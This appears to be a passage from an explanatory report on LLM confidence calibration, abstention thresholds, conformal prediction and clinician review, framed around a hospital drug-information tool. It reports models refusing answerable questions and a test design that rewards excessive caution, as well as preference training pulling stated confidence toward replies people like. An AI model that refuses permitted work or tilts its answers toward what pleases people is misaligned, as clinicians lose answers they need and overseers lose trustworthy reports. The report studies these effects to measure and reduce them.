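Difficulty explains much of the variation. Accuracy changes more with difficulty than stated confidence does, so models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists found this hard-easy effect in people decades ago. On LifeEval, the models in Michael and colleagues' study stated 34% confidence that their guesses were within one year, when the true probability was under 10%, and 81% confidence that they were within 20 years, when it was 92%. Nearly all the models were also underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The hospital may find its model slightly underconfident on ordinary antibiotics and badly overconfident on a child on dialysis, and an average over both would hide the overconfidence.

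Studies also measure different kinds of confidence. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of 0.19 to 0.42 in six reasoning models, while the five in the May study averaged 0.037 on LifeEval. Ozaki and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, added "So, the answer is" and took the probability of the option that followed as its confidence. The two results don't conflict, because the reasoning has often named an option by then, which inflates that option's token probability.

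Another difference is whether the probability refers to the model's ability to answer a question or to the correctness of a single answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 attempts. A confidence of 70% matches its ability exactly, but each attempt is either right or wrong, so the same 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21 when measured against single attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two measures always differ by exactly this variation between attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues prefer to measure confidence against ability, which suits a company deciding how many attempts to pay for. A clinician sees one answer, so the hospital needs the probability that this answer is right.

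Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident. The program that marked the September audit rejected some right answers because of their form, for example "$8.4M" where the reference had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. These problems probably make GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap somewhat too large, but an error of this size would not remove it.

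### Rescaling the score

The easiest remedy is to adjust the confidence the model reports without changing the model itself. The team takes answers that pharmacists have already marked, fits a rule that converts stated confidence into a number closer to the share of answers that were correct, and applies the rule to new answers.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T:

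corrected log-odds = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

This T is unrelated to the temperature setting for generating text. For the 500 answers, a T of about 1.93 makes the observed results most likely. A confidence of 95% has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Dividing the log-odds by 1.93 gives 1.53, which converts back to a confidence of 82%.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a number b. Here the best values are a = 0.53 and b = −0.04, so the result is nearly the same. Histogram binning is simpler still and replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right.

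| Stated | Share right | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82% | 82.1% | 82.2% | 82% |
| 75% | 65% | 63.9% | 63.3% | 65% |
| 55% | 50% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 50% |

On these answers, either kind of scaling reduces the ECE from 0.11 to 0.008, and binning reduces it to zero. All three methods reduce the Brier score to 0.183 and leave the AUROC at 65%. Shen proves that a correction can't change the AUROC if it always turns a higher score into a higher score, because the answers stay in the same order. After the correction, no answer scores above 82%, which is as high as the evidence supports.

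Binning gets a perfect result because it was tested on the same answers used to fit it. The 50% at the lowest level is based on 80 answers, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. The team should fit the rule on one set of marked answers and calculate the ECE and Brier score on another, preferably one about drugs not in the first set.

Researchers disagree about which method to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective, citing older work on neural-network classifiers. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it generally ineffective on code, where Platt scaling, binning and a related method called isotonic regression did about equally well.

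This is probably because temperature scaling can move scores towards or away from 50%, but never across it. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of Shen's science questions and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature reduced the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which can also shift every score downwards, reduced it to 0.030. A large model is unlikely to be wrong more than half the time overall, but it may well be wrong that often on guidelines published after its training, and temperature scaling would not be enough to correct its scores there.

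Platt scaling is a sensible default, but temperature scaling gave a lower ECE in six of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-14B, which was already well calibrated on the science questions, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.033, probably because a rule fitted to 200 questions picks up some noise. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, matched Platt scaling on ECE but reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five. Answers that had different scores then tie, which makes it harder to choose exactly 200 for the pharmacists.

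### Training a model to state better probabilities

Developers can instead try to make the model's own numbers more accurate. Post-training has had mixed results here, and the classic example is that it made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Ozaki and colleagues describe the usual explanation, that training on human preferences shifts the model's probabilities towards replies people like, so they match the chance of being right less closely. The GPT-4 result is old, and current models need to be measured separately.

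A reward for calibration has to make honesty the best policy. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the stated confidence c equals the probability p that the answer is correct, which makes it a proper scoring rule. At p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome isn't proper. Stating 70% would then give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so training would push the model to claim certainty.

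One method, RLCR, gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. A wrong answer stated at 90% loses 0.81 points, and the same answer stated at 20% loses 0.04. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) showed why this works less well in practice than in theory.

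Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the outputs it produces, so a model that almost never states a low confidence is almost never rewarded for doing so. Before this training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. The researchers prove that the training adjustment to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states that value. If one value has 98% of the probability, the total adjustment across all values is at most 4% of the difference between the best and worst reward.

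During Qwen3-8B's training with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model adjusted its average confidence without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model's AUROC on the test questions was clearly higher than before training, as the table below shows. However, its confidence still changed little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

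Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is still 0.6, the same as the success rate, so the model isn't taught to be overconfident. The fine-tuning uses equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model practises stating low confidence. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

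| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 71.9% | 0.469 | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 82.4% | 0.312 | 69.4% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 86.3% | 0.182 | 71.3% |

CalibSFT also improved all three calibration and ranking measures with four other training methods, without lowering average accuracy. The last two columns of the table matter more to a hospital, because they cover subjects other than mathematics and the training questions were all mathematics. On those subjects, the best version's confidence still differed from its accuracy by 18 points on average, and fine-tuning alone lowered the AUROC from 65.7% to 61.2%. A hospital that rents its model can't run this training. It can ask the developer whether the model was trained this way, but it still has to measure and correct the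 confidence score on its own questions.

### When a correction expires

A correction rule is fitted to one model's behavior on one mix of questions, so it may be badly wrong after the developer replaces the model, even if the new model is better. In the September audit, when the folder held only the needed documents, answers in the top confidence range were right about 83% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95% for Fable 5. A rule fitted to Fable 5 would have left GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence almost uncorrected. A newer version can also be worse calibrated than an older one, as *Confidence Bench* found for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The team should refit the rule after changing the model, instructions or search tool, since each can change which answers are right.

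A change in the type of question can make a temperature correction just as unreliable. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on Shen's science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first temperature leaves a stated confidence of 95% at 95%, while the second lowers it to 58%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied this problem in models that judge other models' answers, moving corrections between eight kinds of task, from school mathematics to summaries, in 1,176 combinations. A Platt correction fitted on another task did harm 34% of the time, while a temperature fitted on just 16 marked answers from the new task did harm 9% of the time. The two corrections differ in method as well as in the source of the answers, and each test used only 24 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison still suggests that an hour a pharmacist spends marking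 a few answers from the new task helps more than a correction fitted well on another task.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a team could safely keep the old rule when accuracy on the new task is about the same. The difference in accuracy was only weakly related to how well the correction worked, with a correlation of 0.25 that could easily be chance. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unmarked answers alone. More elaborate methods can also fail on new data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one variant was well calibrated on its own kind of data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the researchers moved it from one set of mathematics questions to another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise found that temperature scaling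 only partly corrected a preference-tuned model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

Facts that changed after the model's cutoff cause a slower failure, because neither the model nor the wording of the questions has to change. Suppose that 40 of the hospital's 300 answers at 95% concerned recent changes and 14 of those were right, while 232 of the other 260 were right. The corrected figure of 82% is then too low for the older facts, at 89%, and far too high for the recent ones, at 35%. A year later, recent changes might account for 80 of every 300 such answers. With the same accuracy in each group, only 75% of the answers would be right, and the tool would still report 82%. (These figures are invented too.)

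A correction based only on stated confidence cannot fix this, because the stated confidence is 95% in both groups. The software has to distinguish the groups another way, such as by whether it found a current document for the question, and correct each group separately. With forty marked answers, the 35% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the pharmacists would need to mark answers to more recent questions than a random sample contains.

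## Deciding when the model should answer, abstain or refer

When the hospital's model gives an answer with 95% confidence, the corrected probability that the answer is right is 82%. Whether the tool should show the answer depends on how much harm a wrong one would do and whether someone else could answer the question instead.

### The correctness threshold

Count a right answer as a gain of 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as a loss of L. If an answer has a probability p of being right, showing it is worth on average

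p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero only when p is greater than the correctness threshold,

t = L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), 75% at L = 3, 90% at L = 9 and 99% at L = 99. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections for the general idea of penalising errors to control abstention.

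Overconfidence matters most when the stated probability is above the threshold and the true one is below it. At L = 3, an answer stated at 95% appears to be worth 0.80 but is really worth 0.28. Both values are positive, so the tool should show the answer. At L = 9, the same answer appears to be worth 0.50 but is really worth −0.80, so the tool should withhold it. If the tool showed all 300 such answers from the pharmacists' test at L = 9, the hospital would lose 240 points, although the stated confidence implied a gain of 150.

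Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences. Someone has to choose L, and the pharmacists can do so by deciding how many right answers they would give up to prevent one wrong one. They will probably want a low L for questions about a tablet's colour and a very high one for questions about a child's infusion rate, so the software needs a different threshold for each type of question. When it can't identify the type, it should use the strictest threshold.

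### Adding the cost of a referral

The threshold changes when a pharmacist can take the question. Let r be the cost of a referral, including the pharmacist's time and the clinician's wait, measured in right answers. If the pharmacist is always right, a referral is worth 1 − r. Showing the model's answer is better only when p(1 + L) − L > 1 − r, which simplifies to

1 − p < r / (1 + L)

At L = 9 and r = 0.5 (invented values), the tool should answer only if its chance of error is below 5%. This is stricter than the 10% correctness threshold because the tool can now get a right answer from a person instead of abstaining. If the burden of a referral outweighs the value of a right answer, abstaining is better than referring and the 10% threshold applies. If pharmacists are themselves wrong with probability e, the limit rises to e + r/(1 + L), or 6% when e is 1%.

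Once the pharmacists have their 200 questions for the week, the tool should answer the remaining questions above the correctness threshold and abstain on those below it.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows what each level of caution buys. The team ranks its test answers from most to least confident. For each possible cut-off, it plots coverage (the share of questions the tool still answers) against risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The table gives some points for the hospital's 1,000 weekly questions, 50 of which the model would answer wrongly. It compares two confidence scores with different AUROCs, using the same bell-curve assumption as before. (All these figures are invented.)

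| Answered by the tool | Sent to pharmacists | Wrong answers left, AUROC 75% | Wrong answers left, AUROC 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 100 | 33 | 18 |
| 800 | 200 | 24 | 10 |
| 600 | 400 | 13 | 3 |

At 80% coverage, the risk is 3% with the weaker score and 1.25% with the better one. Each extra referral removes fewer errors than the one before. With the better score, the first 100 referrals remove 32 errors, the second 100 remove 8, and the next 200 remove 7.

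The cost rule sets the cut-off for referral. At L = 9 and r = 0.5, questions with at least a 5% chance of error should be referred. With the better score, that means about 214 questions a week, close to what the pharmacists can handle. At L = 3, the cut-off rises to 12.5% and the number falls to about 100. If the rule led to 600 referrals a week, the hospital would need more pharmacists or a better score, because raising the cut-off would reduce referrals only by letting through more wrong answers.

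The low-coverage end of a measured curve is somewhat unreliable because it depends on very few errors. A sample with three wrong answers in 600 could easily have had one or seven by chance.

### Telling the model the penalty

A simpler approach is to tell the model the penalty and let it decide whether to answer. An instruction for L = 3 in United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and lists the points for each kind of reply.

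Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric, and tested it on four leading models from 2025 with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Instead of penalizing errors, their instructions offered 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. This gives the same incentive as a penalty of L for errors, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L.

They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they did, the software kept the first answer; otherwise it replied "I don't know". The table shows the average scores at L = 1, where a wrong answer loses one point.

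| Model | Penalty not stated | Not stated, with check | Penalty stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

(The paper lists OpenAI's model as GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, a copy of the notes on its code, lists GPT-5.2.)

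Stating the penalty and adding the check each helped every model. When the instructions did not mention scoring, the check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points because it also withheld some right answers, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues instead had the model pick the better of the first and second answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

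The models had a more serious weakness at high penalties, where they abstained far too little. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at L = 3 and L = 9 all four still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. The difficulty of SimpleQA is not enough to explain this, because a model that knew little but judged its own chances well would abstain from most of the questions and finish above zero.

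AA-Omniscience results from November 2026 allow a rough comparison with newer models. Gemini 4 Carbon (59% right, 5% wrong and most of the rest abstentions) would score about 0.4 at L = 3 and between 0.1 and 0.2 at L = 9. Claude Fable 5.1 (68% right, 22% wrong and about 10% abstentions) would score roughly zero at L = 3 and −1.3 at L = 9. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever L is above about 0.5, despite its lower accuracy.

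So at least one current model scores better than it would by always abstaining, even at a high penalty, which none of the four did in the earlier experiment without the check. The improvement matters, but its size is uncertain because the two tests use different questions and AA-Omniscience does not give the models a value for L.

The hospital should state the penalty in its instructions to the model, because this is easy and seems to help, but it should not rely on the model to apply the penalty correctly. The hospital's software can compare the corrected confidence score with the threshold and withhold the answer if the score is too low.

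### Conformal prediction

A threshold works only as well as the confidence score behind it. Conformal prediction guarantees an average error rate even if the score is badly calibrated. With this method, the tool gives a list of possible answers, and its past mistakes determine how long the list is.

Take questions about maximum doses, for which the model gives each possible dose a probability. The pharmacists first find the right dose for 99 past questions. The software then computes a "strangeness" score for each one, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right dose. A high score means that the model thought the right dose unlikely. The software sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and, for n cases and an error target α, uses the score at position

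⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a target of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

Say that this score is 0.85. For a new question, the tool lists every dose whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every dose with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 4 g a probability of 0.6, 3 g 0.3 and 2 g 0.1, the list contains 4 g and 3 g. (All these numbers are invented.)

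If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the software sorts them all together. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and when it does, the list contains the right dose. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. However, poor probabilities make the lists longer, and a list of eight possible doses is useless even if it includes the right one.

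Researchers in this field use "coverage" to mean the share of lists that contain the right answer. A system with 90% coverage in this sense may still list several doses for every question, leaving the clinician to choose between them.

The guarantee does not extend to a rule of showing the answer when the list contains a single dose and referring the question otherwise. Among 1,000 questions, the method allows about 100 lists without the right dose. If 800 lists contain one dose and all 100 failures are among them, 12.5% of the answers that clinicians see are wrong. The team therefore has to measure the error rate among single-dose answers separately.

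### Deleting doubtful claims from long answers

A long reply has too many possible versions to list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solved this problem by making the reply less specific until it is probably true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is more likely to be true than a statement that names the farm, because it is true wherever in Kentucky he was born.

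Mohri and Hashimoto's method deletes claims with low confidence scores. For example, a pharmacist might check a reply with five claims, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and find that the claim at 0.60 is false. To leave only true claims, the software would have to delete every claim scored 0.60 or lower, so 0.60 becomes the score for the whole reply. After the pharmacists have marked 99 replies this way, the software again takes the 90th smallest reply score and deletes every claim at or below it from new replies. On average, at least 90% of the shortened replies will then contain no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that this rate is at most 91% with 99 marked replies, so the method isn't needlessly cautious.

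The researchers tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 inputs from each of three tasks and checked every claim by hand. To score the claims, GPT-4 wrote five more replies and counted how many contained each claim. For short biographies, the share of replies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the replies lost about half their claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the replies lost a quarter of their claims. For mathematics problems, the gain was similar and the replies lost about a tenth of their claims.

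GPT-4 is an old model. A current one makes fewer mistakes, so the method should remove less of its text. The pattern across the three tasks is more likely to last, since the method has to remove the most text where the model is wrong most often. A hospital would therefore get the shortest replies to questions about the rarest drugs.

The guarantee covers only the truth of the remaining claims, so a filtered reply may still leave out something the reader needs. In one published example, GPT-4's reply to a question about John Estes listed several people with that name and included a request for more information. The filtered reply described only the blues singer Sleepy John Estes. Each remaining claim was true, but the filter had removed the warning that the question was ambiguous. A reply about a drug could lose an exception for older patients in the same way, so the software should keep or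 delete a recommendation and its conditions together.

Deletion can also break an argument, for example by removing the second step of a calculation but leaving the result, so the reader can't follow it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. This suits dose calculations better, though a coherent calculation can still omit a warning.

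### Where the guarantee stops

A 90% guarantee is weaker than it sounds because of chance in the marked cases, differences between patients and changes over time.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of cases that the pharmacists might have marked, and the hospital has only one set. With 99 cases, the true rate for that set will usually lie between about 84% and 95%. With 999, it would usually be within two points of 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation too when they repeatedly split their 50 replies in half, set the cut-off on one half and measured the result on the other. The average was close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because each half was so small.

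A stricter target also requires more cases. For a 1% error target and 99 scores, the cut-off is the score at position 100 × 0.99 = 99, which belongs to the worst case. With fewer than 99 cases, the method can meet the target only by deleting everything.

The average also hides differences between groups. Suppose that nine-tenths of the questions are common ones, for which 95% of the replies contain no false claim, and the other tenth are rare ones, for which only 45% do:

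0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The tool meets its target exactly. Of its 100 faulty replies a week, 55 concern the 100 rare questions, so a clinician who asks about a child on dialysis is more likely than not to get a faulty reply. Telling that clinician that the tool is "90% guaranteed" would be badly misleading.

The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the marked ones, so it no longer holds when the mix changes. If a hospital opens a children's unit and rare questions grow from a tenth to three-tenths of the total, the rate falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%, even though the tool is no worse on either kind of question. The rate can also fall when the developer replaces the model or a new guideline changes the right answers. The method does not detect these changes, and the software goes on deleting claims at the same cut-off.

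### Separate groups and moving cut-offs

One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group. If the pharmacists mark 99 common and 99 rare questions, each group gets its own 90% guarantee. Both guarantees still hold if the proportion of rare questions changes, provided that the questions within each group stay similar to those the pharmacists marked.

Marking enough answers for each group takes time. If the wards ask two questions a week about children on dialysis, the pharmacists need almost a year to collect 99, and the guideline may change in that time. The software must also assign each question to a group before the right answer is known, and a question about a new drug for a child on dialysis belongs to several groups at once. The team therefore can't make the groups as narrow as the individual patient, and has to choose a few in which errors are both more likely and more dangerous.

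Raising the rare group from 45% to 90% also removes text, because it requires a much higher cut-off, and many replies may become nearly empty. The team may decide that referring all such questions is more honest than showing fragments.

Another remedy is to adjust the cut-off as results come in. An adaptive version changes the error target after each marked reply:

next target = current target + γ × (10% − outcome)

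The outcome is 1 if the reply contained an error and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how fast the target adjusts. If γ is 0.01, an error lowers the target by 0.9 percentage points and a correct reply raises it by 0.1. One error in ten replies keeps the target steady. If errors become more frequent, the target falls and the software becomes stricter.

Over a long run, this rule brings the average error rate close to 10% however the questions change, which the ordinary method can't do. But with γ at 0.01, even after 1,000 marked replies, the average is only guaranteed to be within about nine percentage points of that target. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the tool swing between deleting too much and too little. The rule also requires the outcome of each reply, whereas the pharmacists would normally see only the questions that the tool refers to them. Marking a random sample of the replies that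 clinicians receive would use up time now reserved for referrals. And because the rule controls an average over time, most of the errors can still fall in the rare group unless the team runs the rule separately for each group.

These repairs make conformal methods more useful, but they do not give the hospital a guarantee about any individual patient. They are best used as a disciplined way to choose a cut-off from marked cases, with error rates for each group reported alongside the average.

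### When the tool abstains too often

A tool that always abstains makes no false statements and is of no use. The threshold t treats an abstention as worth zero, as if the clinician were no worse off than before asking. That may be wrong at three in the morning, when a nurse needs to know whether to give the next dose and no pharmacist is on duty. The nurse may delay treatment, guess, or ask a public chatbot that has no access to the hospital's guidelines. If abstaining does harm a, the threshold becomes

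(L − a) / (1 + L)

At L = 9, the confidence needed to answer falls from 90% to 80% if a is 1, and to 50% if a is 4. An urgent question with no human alternative can therefore justify a less certain answer, but it is a stronger reason to keep a pharmacist on call, who could give a better answer.

Abstaining can prevent many wrong answers while losing few right ones. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to make its best guess. Without the instruction, the model was right on 16.0% of the questions, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. With it, the model was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%. Guessing added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so abstaining was the better policy for any L above about 0.1.

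That won't hold for every model and every instruction. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to abstain with a software gate, using 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered none of the questions they should have declined, but each also refused one of the ten questions that the supplied text answered. The gate scored agreement between three replies, agreement after rewording the question, and overlap with the supplied text. It refused none of the answerable questions.

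However, the gate let through seven of ten answers to questions on which two supplied sources contradicted each other. The models had picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in words that matched the text. A hospital whose store contains both the old and the new version of a guideline would have this problem. Combining the instruction and the gate caught all ten conflicts when used with the two GPT-4o models, but it kept the needless refusal.

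One refusal in ten questions is very weak evidence of a 10% rate, and these models are long out of date. A larger test in the same paper shows how easily a team can overlook the problem. Hintsanen gave the models 100 general questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true. The gate abstained on 98 to 100 of them. A program that never answers would get a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish good judgement from excessive caution.

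The hospital can measure over-abstention by running its test questions with and without the threshold. Suppose the threshold withholds 150 of 1,000 answers, of which 120 are right and 30 are wrong (invented figures). At L = 9 the threshold is worthwhile, because the wrong answers would have lost 270 points and the right ones would have gained only 120. At L = 3 the wrong answers would have lost only 90 points, so the threshold is too strict. The team should make this calculation separately for children, for patients with failing kidneys and for recently approved drugs, because a strict threshold will withhold the most answers in such groups, where clinicians may most need help.

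## Presenting answers to the person who decides

Some wrong answers will pass the confidence threshold, and the hospital then depends on clinicians to notice them. Suppose that 5% of the tool's answers are wrong and the clinicians who read them catch 60% of the wrong ones. The share that remains is

5% × (1 − 0.6) = 2%

or 20 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 50. The 60% is an average, and it can hide a weak spot. Of the hospital's 50 errors, 36 were among 900 ordinary questions and 14 among 100 rare or recent ones. If clinicians catch 27 of the 36 but only 3 of the 14, they have caught 60% overall, yet 11% of the answers to rare questions are still wrong. This pattern is plausible, because people recognise a wrong dose more easily for a drug they prescribe every day. (All these figures are invented.)

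### How many errors physicians catch

Experiments suggest that 60% is optimistic. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. It ran on the open model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

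The published counts also show what happened when CORA was wrong.

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions, 467 right afterwards | 48 decisions, 31 right afterwards |
| Wrong | 171 decisions, 110 right afterwards | 44 decisions, none right afterwards |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. At that rate, if 5% of a system's answers were wrong, 3.3% would still be wrong after the physician's review. In all 31 cases, the physician had known the right answer before seeing CORA's, and when both were wrong at the start, seeing CORA's answer and sources never led the physician to the right one.

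CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and the physicians who checked its answers were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. The main reason is that they kept their own wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right. Human checking can therefore lower accuracy, but this result is a poor argument for removing the clinician, because the exam-style questions already contained the relevant facts. On a ward, the clinician may be the only one who notices that the question doesn't mention the patient's dialysis.

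The study had no group that took a second look without CORA, so some of the changes may have come from thinking again. A stronger model would also make fewer errors. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93.0% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. Physicians might not catch a larger share of the remaining errors, however, and they might catch a smaller share if those errors were subtler.

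### Experiments with planted errors

Other researchers have planted wrong advice, which lets them control when it appears. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

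When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. These readers were judging images with a simulated product, so the percentages may not carry over to written answers about drugs. The simulated product's error rate was also 30%, far above the hospital's 5%. At 5%, clinicians see 19 right answers for every wrong one, which gives them more reason to stop checking.

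Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice.

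In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists took away much of the benefit. The people who gain most from a tool therefore seem to be the least able to catch its mistakes. A hospital that offers its tool mainly to junior doctors at night should expect them to catch a smaller share of its mistakes than senior pharmacists would in a test.

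### Trials of physicians with and without a model

Randomised trials usually measure whether access to a model improves decisions overall, so their results don't separate the benefit of good advice that physicians accept from the harm of bad advice that they fail to reject. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

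*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with more encouraging results. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer and were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In the other (Everett et al., 2026), physicians used the AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI again had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

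A model working alone on a written case benefits from the work of someone who has already examined the patient, decided what matters and typed it out, so it would be wrong to conclude that the physician adds nothing.

### When people describe their own problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how important that work is. They gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had considered. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

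When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

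Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details that the model needed. The models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, but many participants left it out of their final answer. Participants had little basis for choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions that participants finally listed were correct. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

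These models are old, and a clinician knows far better than a patient which details matter. The finding about testing is more likely to hold for the hospital. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the results were better and only weakly related to those with real people. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide to the results with real people. The team should therefore watch clinicians use the tool, including how they phrase questions and what they write down afterwards.

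### What readers infer from the wording

Someone who can't judge an answer's content has to go by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

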